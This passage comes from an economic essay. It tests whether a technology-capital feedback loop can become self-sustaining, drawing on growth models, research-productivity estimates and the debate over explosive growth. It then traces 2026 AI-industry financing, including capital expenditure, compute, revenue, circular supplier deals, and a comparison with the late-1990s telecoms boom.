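Whether the loop passes the threshold depends heavily on β. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated β by comparing research effort with its results. They measured effort as research spending divided by the wages of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. In the United States, this number rose 23-fold after the 1930s, but productivity grew no faster. The yield per researcher fell by a factor of 41.

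To turn this into β, they divided the rate at which research became less productive, about 5 per cent a year, by the rate at which technology advanced, about 1.5 per cent a year, and got 3.4 for the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti (2026) use 3 in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, drawing on the later published version of the same work. β has no units because it is one percentage divided by another.

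For computer chips, Bloom and colleagues found a β of only 0.2. Chip makers needed 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling transistor density every two years, but density also grew by 35 per cent a year. It would be a mistake to use 0.2 in the model, where it would give a very strong loop, because A stands for the productivity of the whole economy. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip does not double the productivity of a hairdresser or a farm.

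The table gives the loop gain for the two economy-wide estimates, with λ set at 1.

| α | Loop gain at β = 3 | Loop gain at β = 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| 0.7 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| 0.8 | 1.67 | 1.47 |

Economists usually estimate α from the share of income that goes to owners of capital, which has long been around one third. At that value the loop fades even with λ = 1, a generous assumption that amounts to machines doing all the research. The threshold for a self-sustaining loop is an α of 0.67 if β is 3, and 0.71 if β is 3.4.

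When such a loop fades, it fades slowly. Suppose α = 1/3, β = 3 and technology initially grows at 2 per cent a year. By the time technology has doubled, capital has grown 2.8-fold, but ideas are eight times harder to find, so technology's growth has fallen to 0.7 per cent a year. After another doubling, it is 0.25 per cent. If capital kept pace throughout, the first doubling would take about 61 years and the second another 172. Technology would never stop improving, and someone who lived through the first few decades might easily mistake the loop for one that sustains itself.

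These numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. Bloom and colleagues measured how human research became less productive, and the model applies their result to machines, which may run into different difficulties. The model also keeps α fixed, although AI is meant to let machines do more kinds of work.

Other researchers doubt that ideas are the problem. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* reports an April 2025 study by Teresa Fort and colleagues, who counted patents instead of inferring ideas from growth. They estimate that the average American firm's patents per dollar of research have risen by 50 per cent since 1977. The figures vary too much to confirm the rise, but they show no sign of the steep fall that β = 3 would suggest. Breakthrough patents, which differ from earlier patents but resemble later ones, tripled per research dollar. However, the average patent's stock-market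 value has fallen, and other research finds that less productive firms have gained market share from more productive ones.

Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, because firms may have become more willing to patent what they find. But even if Fort and colleagues are right, that does little to sustain the loop, because an invention that attracts no customers brings in no money for the next one. The loop would then be weakest at the step from technology to revenue, which better research equipment would not strengthen.

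Growth theorists also disagree about why more researchers have not brought faster growth. In *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, Trammell explains that one school thinks a larger population spreads its researchers over more products, so each product gets the same amount of attention as before. Trammell thinks ideas becoming harder to find accounts for most of the slowdown, but not all of it. Under the theory that researchers are spread over more products, full automation might make growth rise without limit but relatively slowly, because no research team, however large, could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes.

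### Tasks that hold back the rest

A more serious objection is that the output equation makes it too easy for capital to replace labour. In that equation, an economy with enough machines can produce any amount with hardly any workers. Aghion and colleagues think many tasks are complements, so doing more of one is of little use without the others.

An electrician, for instance, may spend two hours of each job on wiring and one on paperwork. If software does all the paperwork instantly, she can do 50% more jobs in the same time. Improving the software further cannot help her, because she still has to do the wiring. Economists call tasks like the wiring "weak links".

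The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another. In the output equation above, it is 1. When it is below 1, the scarcest task limits total output, however plentiful the others become. Aghion and colleagues show that partial automation then cannot make growth explode, whatever the value of α. For growth to explode, machines would have to take over every essential task.

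Jones and Tonetti calculate what happens if some tasks become infinitely productive and the rest stay as they are. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, doing all software work instantly and for free would raise American output by only 2 per cent, because software makes up about 2 per cent of the economy. Doing the same for all cognitive labour, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise output by half. The gain from automating cognitive labour falls to a little under a fifth at their preferred elasticity of 0.3, while at 0.75 output more than triples. The result therefore depends heavily on the elasticity, which nobody can observe directly for work that no machine has yet done.

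Weak links also explain why α is not the share of tasks that machines do, although Aghion and colleagues interpret it that way in the simple model. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks had passed to machines and when, a method they call heroic. By their estimate, machines did 33 per cent of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. Over the same period, capital's share of income rose only from 35 to 42 per cent, because machines made the automated tasks cheap and people spent a smaller part of their income on each. If α and λ were both 0.81, the loop gain would be about 1.4 and the American economy should already be accelerating. If α is instead 0.42, capital's share of income in 2023, the loop gain is under 0.6 even with λ = 1.

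The economist William Baumol noticed the same effect in 1967. Farming and manufacturing became far more productive and shrank as a share of the economy, while services that were hard to improve took a growing share. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, workers still earn about two thirds of all income as machines come closer to doing every task, because the few tasks left to workers are essential and expensive.

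Some weak links might remain even if machines did everything. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, but power stations are only modestly more efficient, and the laws of thermodynamics limit how much better they can get, however intelligent the system designing them. Aghion and colleagues make a similar point about research: AI could be better than any human at making discoveries, but it cannot increase the number there are to make.

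### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

If the loop were already causing runaway growth, economic statistics should show it. Nordhaus (2021) looked for signs of this in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* He first simulated an economy with a constant number of workers, in which technology makes capital 10 per cent more productive each year. According to Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, he set the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital, such as computers, at 1.25. Machines can then replace people fairly easily, so growth speeds up and capital takes a rising share of income, even though the pace of innovation stays constant.

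Nordhaus derived six predictions from this and compared them with data for the United States. Four failed. Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy* describes several of the tests. Productivity growth should have been speeding up, the prices of investment goods (buildings and machinery as well as computers) should have been falling ever faster relative to wages, and the stock of capital should have been rising rapidly relative to output, but none of this was happening.

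Two tests pointed towards a singularity. One was capital's share of income, which was rising slowly, and the other was the make-up of the capital stock. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online summary, notes that capital's share should approach 100 per cent before a singularity. In Jones and Tonetti's figures, the share has risen further, from 33 per cent in 2000 to 42 per cent in 2023, but it remains far below that level.

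Nordhaus concluded that there would be no singularity before 2100. His tests give good evidence that computers had not set off a runaway loop in the American economy by the time he wrote. They are less useful for predicting what happens next, because his data predate the recent boom in AI, and an acceleration confined to a few AI companies might not show up in national figures until those companies had grown very large.

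In simulations by Jones and Tonetti that assume automation continues at its historical pace, growth looks the same for about 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or people permanently keep 3 per cent of them. Growth then explodes under full automation but nearly stops if people keep those tasks. These results suggest that an economy can fail the same tests today that it failed in Nordhaus's analysis and still be heading for explosive growth.

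### The case for explosive growth

Economists who expect explosive growth usually mean a much higher growth rate, not infinite output. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) ask whether AI could make the economy grow about ten times faster, much as the Industrial Revolution did. Raising annual growth from 2 to 20 per cent would cut the time an economy takes to double from 35 years to less than four.

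A richer economy can build more machines right away, but it cannot produce more adults for at least eighteen years, and rich countries tend to have fewer children anyway. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* argues that this is why growth stopped accelerating. For most of the past 10,000 years, more output fed more people, who produced more output and had more ideas. That connection broke in the late nineteenth century, when richer families no longer had more children. AI workers could restore it, because a company can use its profits to buy more of them.

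In the model, this means α rises towards 1, so 1/(1−α) grows without limit and eventually exceeds any value of β, as long as capital contributes something to research. An economy in which machines can do everything will therefore find ideas faster and faster, however hard they become to find. Erdil and Besiroglu add that a rapid expansion of the AI workforce, or a burst of automation within a few years, could greatly increase output before any such long-run effect.

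However, full automation would not necessarily bring fast growth immediately. With α = 1, output is proportional to capital. In the example above, $250 of capital produces $100 a year, society invests a fifth of that, and a twentieth of the capital wears out, so capital grows by 3 per cent a year. To reach 30 per cent with the same rate of investment, machines would have to produce output worth their own cost in about seven months, rather than the two and a half years in the example. This is conceivable, since an AI system that did a professional's work on hardware costing half her yearly salary would do so in about six months.

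Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine counterarguments, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the pace of automation, and find none that decisively rules out explosive growth. They still caution against high confidence in it, because energy, land and capital may take time to accumulate and nobody knows how strictly governments will regulate AI. Their conclusion is more modest than it first appears, because finding no single objection decisive doesn't settle how likely it is that several of them would together prevent explosive growth.

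Epoch AI, a research organisation, built a larger model to combine these considerations. *GATE* (2025) links spending on compute to better AI, better AI to the automation of tasks, and automation to growth and further investment. It includes adjustment costs, which make it more expensive to build quickly than slowly, and it assumes that ideas become harder to find. Users can change the assumptions to see which ones an explosion requires, but they cannot learn from the model whether those assumptions are true.

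### The case for a slow acceleration

Jones and Tonetti make the most detailed recent argument that acceleration will take time, using a model in which automation, ideas and growth strengthen one another. They estimate that freezing automation at its 1950 level would have eliminated 87 per cent of the growth in American productivity since then, because better machines raised productivity most when firms also used them for more tasks. This estimate supports the feedback claim better than any text by Land does.

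Their forecasts nevertheless show growth accelerating slowly. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than under constant growth. In a faster scenario, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 per cent, roughly twice the United States average over 150 years, passes 6 per cent by 2030 and becomes infinite around 2060, once machines have taken over the last task.

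Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) replied that growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040 in this fastest scenario, and that at least 30 per cent is more likely because automation will come earlier. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also traces the disagreement largely to weak links. People who expect AI to do nearly every job soon see few weak links left to hold growth back, while those who expect some essential jobs to stay with humans for decades conclude from the same equations that weak links will limit growth. Better historical data will not settle this, because machines have never done the jobs in question.

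Other critics accept that AI will become extremely capable. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* expects an "intelligence explosion" and much faster scientific progress, but considers Erdil and Besiroglu's growth forecasts far too high. It objects to their use of growth theory, particularly the model in which output is proportional to capital. Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future*, also thinks growth may well accelerate, though weak links will slow it. He notes that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive.

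Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that technology could develop many times faster with little change in GDP growth. Suppose a household spends $40 a month on computing, and the price falls by 90 per cent. If the household buys the same amount as before, it saves $36 a month. If the price then falls by another 90 per cent, the household saves only another $3.60, although the proportional improvement is the same. Someone who measures acceleration by the price of computation might therefore see Land's runaway process even while output per worker grows at its usual rate.

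### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that customers buy everything the economy produces and that investors always put the same share of output into new capital. Real investors need to expect a profit, and Aghion and colleagues describe how rapid innovation could eliminate that profit. If each invention makes the last one obsolete almost at once, nobody earns enough from an invention to pay for the human research behind it, and growth would taper off.

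Ownership does not appear in the equations either. If machines did all the work, their owners would receive all the income, and everyone else would depend on taxes or gifts. The model's predicted growth would be the same whether a million families owned the machines or five companies did. It would also be the same if people had lost all influence over what the machines produced, which is the danger Kulveit and his co-authors describe.

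The model includes energy in capital, K, and treats all capital as interchangeable. But a data centre produces nothing without electricity, and doubling spending on chips will not help if the power station takes five years to build. A shortage of either compute or electricity can therefore limit output, even in an economy with no workers.

The condition for acceleration contains α, β and λ, but not the investment share s. If a tax on investment permanently halved s, capital would be scarcer and the acceleration would come later, but a loop with a gain above 1 would still accelerate. Land complains that societies spend the golden eggs instead of reinvesting them, but in this model that only delays the acceleration, unless societies invest an ever smaller share. Rules about who may do a job could matter more, because they can limit α. Suppose laws that require human doctors, judges and inspectors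 kept α at 0.6 when it would otherwise have reached 0.7. With β at 3, the loop gain would be 0.83 instead of 1.11, and growth would fade.

### How much of Land's picture survives

Land's strongest evidence is two centuries of growth in which technology and capital have fed each other. The model can reproduce such a history with a gain well below 1, provided that something outside the loop keeps driving growth. Over those two centuries, the outside push came from growing populations and a rising share of people going into research. That share cannot rise forever, and many populations have stopped growing. Without a substitute for those extra researchers, technology and capital would still feed each other, but the loop would slow down.

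AI might be that substitute. If machines do nearly all essential work, including research, the gain could rise above 1 and the self-sustaining claim could become true. Land would then have been right about a future economy, though not about the one he described in 1994. The autonomy claim still would not follow, because the gain depends partly on which tasks people allow machines to do.

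## From investment to compute to revenue and back

In the growth model, investment becomes capital at once and customers buy whatever the capital produces. The AI industry's loop is slower and less certain, and outside investors add money at almost every stage.

Outsiders learned much more about this circuit when Anthropic prepared to go public. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and added third-quarter results a week later in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). OpenAI has postponed its listing until at least 2027, so most figures about it come from press reports citing unnamed sources.

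### Money to compute

Amazon, Alphabet (which owns Google), Microsoft and Meta spent over $400 billion on capital expenditure in 2025. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined plans for 2026 at about $640 billion in January and $720–740 billion by the end of October. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 per cent more than a year earlier.

The table also includes the companies' free cash flow, the cash left from their operations after capital expenditure. The plans come from Fitzgerald, and the quarterly figures come from the Financial Times, as reported in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

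| Company | Capital expenditure, third quarter | Free cash flow, third quarter | Plan for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.8bn | −$33.5bn | $220bn |
| Alphabet | over $50bn | −$9.1bn | $195–205bn |
| Microsoft | $45.2bn | $18.6bn | $170bn |
| Meta | $35bn | −$2.1bn | $135–145bn |

Some of this spending is not for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses and the data centres also run ordinary websites. SpaceX, which owns xAI, is another big spender besides these four. Finance.ua reports that it planned $88.1 billion for 2026 and $278 billion for its Colossus data centres in 2027. The first Colossus opened in 2024 with about 100,000 chips and a power supply of roughly 150 megawatts. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts, roughly six times the power of the first.

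The lag in this link is more than a year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. A laboratory can rent computers at short notice, but at a higher price. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, and that the company says this compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its long-term contracts.

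That premium shows that more investment does not always buy proportionally more compute. If chip makers can't increase production this year, laboratories that double their spending only bid up the price of the available chips. Suppliers may use the extra money to build factories, but those will open years later. Capital expenditure can therefore rise faster than compute. It can also rise more slowly when each new generation of chips does more work per dollar.

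### Memory chips, power and grid connections

An AI chip must fetch a model's parameters from memory to use them. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. If each chip comes with 250 gigabytes of fast memory, the laboratory needs four chips just to hold the model, however fast the chips calculate. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of this memory, and new factories take years to build, so extra orders raise prices long before they increase supply.

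Electricity is a different kind of limit, because it is cheap compared with the chips that use it. A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours, which cost about $530 million at $60 each. If the data centre contains $30 billion worth of chips that will be out of date in five years, the chips lose $500 million of their value every month. An owner whose power arrives a month late therefore loses about as much as a year of electricity would cost, and will pay a great deal to get it sooner.

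Paying more often won't get a data centre developer connected to the grid sooner. Before a grid operator connects a large new customer, it has to work out whether the extra demand would overload its lines, and somebody may have to build and pay for new lines or a power station. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees electricity markets in the United States, ordered all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Anthropic has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades that its own data centres need, but it is still working out what to do about those it leases.

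Fitzgerald reports that in October Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. Delays like this create negative feedback in the loop, since a rush to build lengthens the queue and raises the cost of building. They may also protect investors from some overinvestment by limiting how many unwanted data centres can be built in a year.

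### Compute to capability

Tom's Hardware calculates that at least 66 per cent of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude, rather than on serving customers. A laboratory spends this money on models it has yet to sell, and learns only months later what they can do.

Epoch AI publishes the broadest measure of the result, the Epoch Capabilities Index. No model has taken every test, and new models soon get nearly full marks on the old ones, so Epoch uses all the results together to estimate each test's difficulty and each model's capability. A teacher could compare pupils who sat different but overlapping exams in much the same way. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It has risen by about 14 points a year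 since the end of 2024.

Over the same period, the four big companies roughly tripled their yearly capital expenditure, from about $250 billion in 2024, so a steady yearly gain on this index has required more spending each year. The index can't establish that returns are diminishing, though they appear to be, because its points have no natural size. The step from 150 to 160 may be worth far more to customers than the step from 130 to 140, and the value of each step may rise faster than its cost.

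METR, a research group that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's table of January 2026, this 50 per cent time horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. METR later corrected its method, which reduced the estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent. It considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long.

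So the more useful of the two measures stopped working just as spending reached its highest level. It is also of limited use to anyone who hopes to sell the model, because it is based on tasks the model completes only half the time. A company may need a model to succeed 99 times in 100 before it can use the results without a person checking them. At that success rate, the horizon is much shorter.

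Neither measure shows how much of the improvement came from extra compute. Laboratories also find better training methods and better data, and AI now does part of that research. If better methods account for most of the gain, investment still matters because researchers need compute to test their ideas, but each dollar spent on chips buys less improvement than the two trends suggest.

### Capability to revenue

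Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than almost anyone expected. It rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, and reached $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), citing the company's filing, reports that Anthropic's revenue run rate was $81 billion by 31 October, up $10 billion in a month.

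OpenAI's annualized revenue is about $50 billion. It did not change between the end of September and the end of November, which left the company nearly 20 per cent below its own target for the quarter, according to EconoTimes's *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). A figure of $70 billion circulated in September, but it included the gross revenue of OpenAI's partners, according to Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a hostile commentary that draws on the Financial Times and the Wall Street Journal.

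| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter | $17.0bn | about $10bn |
| Growth on the second quarter | 47% | about 50% |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $0.6bn | $10.9bn or $13.5bn |
| Latest run rate | $81bn (31 October) | about $50bn (end of November) |
| Origin of the figures | Company filing, unaudited | Press reports, partly from unnamed sources |

One estimate of OpenAI's loss comes from The Information, as reported in *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (PYMNTS, 2026), and the other comes from the Financial Times, as reported in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). The revenue figures may not be quite comparable either. When cloud companies resell Claude, Anthropic counts the share they keep as a marketing cost, so its revenue includes that share. If OpenAI's $50 billion leaves out its partners' share,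 Anthropic's lead is smaller than it looks.

A good model can bring in money within weeks. OpenAI's sales jumped after it released GPT-6 in September. But customers were much less enthusiastic about its successor, GPT-6.2, and sales stopped growing. So a laboratory can pay for another round of training and get hardly any new revenue from it.

A company's new revenue may also come from a rival. On OpenRouter, a service that sells developers access to many models, OpenAI's share of business spending on OpenAI and Anthropic rose from about 20 per cent in January to nearly 60 per cent after GPT-6 appeared, then fell to the mid-30s. OpenRouter handles only a small part of the market, so these shares are a rough guide. When a customer moves $100 a month from Claude to ChatGPT, OpenAI earns a return on its investment, but the industry as a whole earns nothing more. The loop strengthens across the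 industry only when customers spend more in total.

Falling prices also hold back revenue. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion because the company sold much more. It had to ration its models because, it says, "customer demand exceeds available compute".

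### How much of the spending customers cover

A simple way to test whether the industry pays for itself is to divide what its customers spend by what it invests. With the run rates that circulated before the correction, $70 billion for OpenAI and $65 billion for Anthropic, and with $725 billion of planned capital expenditure, this self-financing ratio was 19 per cent. With the later figures it is

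($50bn + $81bn) / $730bn ≈ 18 per cent.

The ratio barely changed, but only because Anthropic's growth happened to cancel the correction to OpenAI's figure.

By this measure, less than a fifth of the money that goes into the loop comes back out. But the data centres belong to four other companies, not to the two laboratories, and those companies also use them for their own businesses. Microsoft sells AI in its office software, and Meta uses AI to choose advertisements. The ratio counts all the spending but leaves out that revenue, so it makes the industry look worse than it is.

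Counting the cloud companies' revenue instead would far overstate revenue from AI, because many cloud customers have nothing to do with AI. In the third quarter Amazon's cloud business took in $46 billion. Google's took in $30.7 billion, more than twice as much as a year earlier, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026), and Microsoft's Azure took in $33.2 billion, according to Ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*. At that rate the three would take in about $440 billion a year, or 60 per cent of the planned spending. Adding the laboratories' revenue would make the overstatement worse, because some of the same money would be counted twice. If a customer pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic pays Google $50 of it for compute, the two companies report revenue of $150, but only $100 has come in from outside.

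Some of the laboratories' revenue also comes from companies within the same circle of investment and revenue. Khaleej Times reports that Meta is one of Anthropic's largest customers but has been trying to use Claude less. Meta's payments count in the numerator of the ratio, and its data centres count in the denominator.

OpenAI spent about $2 for every dollar it took in during the third quarter, so its $50 billion in revenue cannot pay for any new data centres. If the ratio were calculated from the two laboratories' profits instead of their revenue, it would be negative.

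The last difficulty is that a data centre lasts for years. If the buildings and chips last six years on average, one year's spending of $730 billion, spread over that time, comes to about $122 billion a year, slightly less than the two laboratories' combined revenue run rate. But if the companies spent the same amount every year, the yearly cost would reach $730 billion by the sixth year. Revenue would have to grow about sixfold to cover that, not counting electricity or staff.

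The laboratories' own accounts look better. In the third quarter, Anthropic and OpenAI had combined revenue of $27 billion and costs of $38 billion to $41 billion, so revenue covered 66 to 70 per cent of costs. On its own, Anthropic came close to breaking even, and $2.0 billion of its costs were a non-cash charge for a scheme that matches employees' donations.

The loop gain depends on what one extra dollar brings back, but these ratios compare totals, so none of them measures it. Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of the revenue that came with extra compute. Its compute bill for the first nine months rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 per cent, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). That implies a total of about $18.8 billion. Subtracting the first half leaves about $9.8 billion for the third quarter, roughly $4.3 billion more than in the second. Revenue rose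 by $5.4 billion between the same two quarters, so each extra dollar of compute came with about $1.27 of extra revenue. The same calculation for the previous quarter gives more than $3.

The $1.27 figure does not show that the gain is above 1, because Anthropic also has to pay its staff and the companies that resell Claude, and only what remains can go back into compute. However, the figure would be higher without the short-term contracts, which made each computer more expensive, and without any training whose results Anthropic will sell next year. One quarter is also very little evidence. It suggests that the most successful laboratory is close to covering its present operations with money from customers, while the construction programme around it depends on money from elsewhere.

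### Who pays for the rest

Until recently, the four big companies funded their capital expenditure mostly with cash from advertising, online shopping and cloud computing. Their operating cash flow exceeded their capital expenditure by $144.3 billion in the first nine months of 2025, but by only $1.3 billion in the same period of 2026, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), a Turkish summary of their accounts. Operating cash flow had grown by 24 per cent and capital expenditure by 93 per cent.

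The companies have covered part of the shortfall by returning less money to their shareholders. Alphabet and Meta spent more than $66 billion buying back their own shares in the first nine months of 2025 and nothing in the same months of 2026. Alphabet then began selling shares, raising $12.4 billion in the third quarter, and borrowed another $28.7 billion. Meta hopes to raise up to $95 billion from investors. SpaceX has agreed to a $40 billion deal with Apollo, an investment company, to lease chips and other hardware, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*.

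The laboratories depend on investors even more. Anthropic and its founders sold $81.3 billion of shares in November, in the largest stock-market debut ever, and Anthropic raised another $26 billion privately. About $105 billion of this went to the company, three times its revenue for the first nine months of the year. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), which cites The Information.

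Suppliers provide part of the money. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, while Anthropic has promised to buy at least $110 billion of cloud computing from Amazon. Google has committed up to $40 billion and will receive about $121 billion in orders. Nvidia agreed to buy $10 billion of Anthropic's privately placed shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*. Finance.ua reports that the chip suppliers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom are also supporting Meta's share sale.

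Critics call such deals circular. If Amazon invests $1 in Anthropic and Anthropic spends it on Amazon's computers, Amazon records $1 of revenue although nobody outside the two companies has bought anything. But even if Amazon invests the full $33 billion, that would cover only 30 per cent of what Anthropic has promised to buy, and for Google the share is about a third. Anthropic has to get the rest from customers or other investors. The deals can also make good business sense, since a supplier that knows its customer well may judge the risk better than a bank.

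But they do tie the companies' fortunes together. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* explains that Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic its compute, resell Claude and compete with Anthropic. If Anthropic had to cut its spending, Amazon and Google would lose an important customer and a large part of their investment at once.

### How a fall could spread

Anthropic has signed contracts for about $895 billion of future spending, nearly all of it on compute. Reuters found that about 80 per cent of an earlier total, $518 billion, was for payments that Anthropic could not cancel or would owe even if it did not use the computers. Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

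Fixed costs magnify the effect of revenue changes on profit. For example, a laboratory with revenue of $100 billion, compute contracts of $80 billion and other costs of $15 billion would make a profit of $5 billion. If its revenue fell by 10 per cent and it couldn't cut its costs, it would lose $5 billion. If its revenue rose by 10 per cent instead and it had enough computers to serve the new customers, its profit would triple to $15 billion.

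When a laboratory makes a loss, its shares fall, and so does the value of its cloud company's stake. Lenders then see the cloud company as weaker and charge it more to borrow, so it cancels a data centre. The chip maker sells less as a result and has less to invest in laboratories. In a good year, all these effects can reverse, which is how the same financing sped up the boom.

Anthropic warns investors that its suppliers rely on outside financing to buy chips, and that if this financing became scarce, "contracted capacity may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". A laboratory with plenty of customers could therefore run short of compute because its suppliers could not raise enough money.

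Some signs of strain appeared in the autumn of 2026. The four big companies lost almost $900 billion of market value after their third-quarter results. Alphabet's profit fell partly because of an $8.7 billion loss on its investments in other companies. When Anthropic went public, the Nasdaq had dropped more than 11 per cent since early October, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). OpenAI sold shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, below the roughly $1.4 trillion it had sought, as Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*.

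But investors ordered nearly seven times as many Anthropic shares as were on sale, and the four companies hardly changed their spending plans. Investors had become choosier about which companies to back but had not lost interest in AI. Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit at the end of September, before the share sale. About half of its commitments, or $450 billion, fall due by the end of 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. If revenue from customers covered only Anthropic's other costs, the $146.6 billion and the proceeds of the share sale would together cover a little over half of the $450 billion.

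### Expectations as a source of capital

An investor who buys a share pays mostly for profits that the company has yet to make. A standard formula values a company at next year's profit divided by the difference between the return that investors demand and the rate at which they expect profit to grow. If they expect $10 billion next year, demand 10 per cent and predict growth of 6 per cent for ever, the company is worth

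$10bn / (0.10 − 0.06) = $250bn.

If investors cut their forecast of a company's growth from 6 to 5 per cent, its value can fall by a fifth, from $250 billion to $200 billion, even though it has lost no customers. Investors valued Anthropic at 18 times its run rate when it went public, and OpenAI at 25 times, so they were paying for a lot of future growth.

Forecasts about AI can therefore be partly self-fulfilling, as in Land's "hyperstition", because they raise the price at which laboratories can sell shares to pay for compute. Anthropic's prospectus cites an estimate that AI will add $22.5 trillion to the world economy by 2031 and suggests that this is probably too low.

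A laboratory has to forecast its growth because it must order data-centre compute more than a year before it can sell anything with it. Anthropic's growth fell from 144 to 47 per cent in a single quarter, so it would be reasonable to forecast either that revenue will keep growing by 47 per cent a quarter or that growth will slow to 15 per cent. After 15 months, revenue would be almost seven times as large at the faster rate but would only double at the slower one. A manager who orders enough compute for the faster rate will have more than three times what she needs if growth slows to 15 per cent. If she orders for the slower rate and growth stays at 47 per cent, she will have to turn most of her customers away.

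OpenAI told investors to expect revenue of $105 billion in 2027. If its run rate starts that year at $50 billion and grows by the same percentage every month, it has to grow by about 12 per cent a month and end the year near $190 billion. Anthropic grew by 14 per cent in October, so this is possible, but OpenAI did not grow in the two months before December.

While expectations rise, outside money can keep the loop accelerating at any self-financing ratio, including 18 per cent. The claim that the loop is self-sustaining is tested when expectations stop rising and the industry has to fund itself from customer revenue.

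### The telecoms boom

In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid fibre-optic cables across continents and oceans because they expected enormous growth in internet traffic. UUNET, a subsidiary of the telephone company WorldCom, spread the claim that traffic was doubling every 100 days. *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 1998) found that traffic had grown that fast only for a short time around 1995 and 1996, and had since doubled about once a year.

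Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows more than twelvefold in a year and about 2,000-fold in three years, while traffic that doubles every year grows only eightfold in three years. A company that built for the faster rate but got the slower one would have about 250 times the capacity it needed after three years.

Suppliers helped finance the mistake. Lucent, which made telephone equipment, agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young company that offered wireless connections to offices. Winstar spent much of the money on Lucent's equipment, and Lucent recorded the sales. In April 2001 Lucent refused to lend any more, and Winstar went bankrupt within weeks without repaying the loan.

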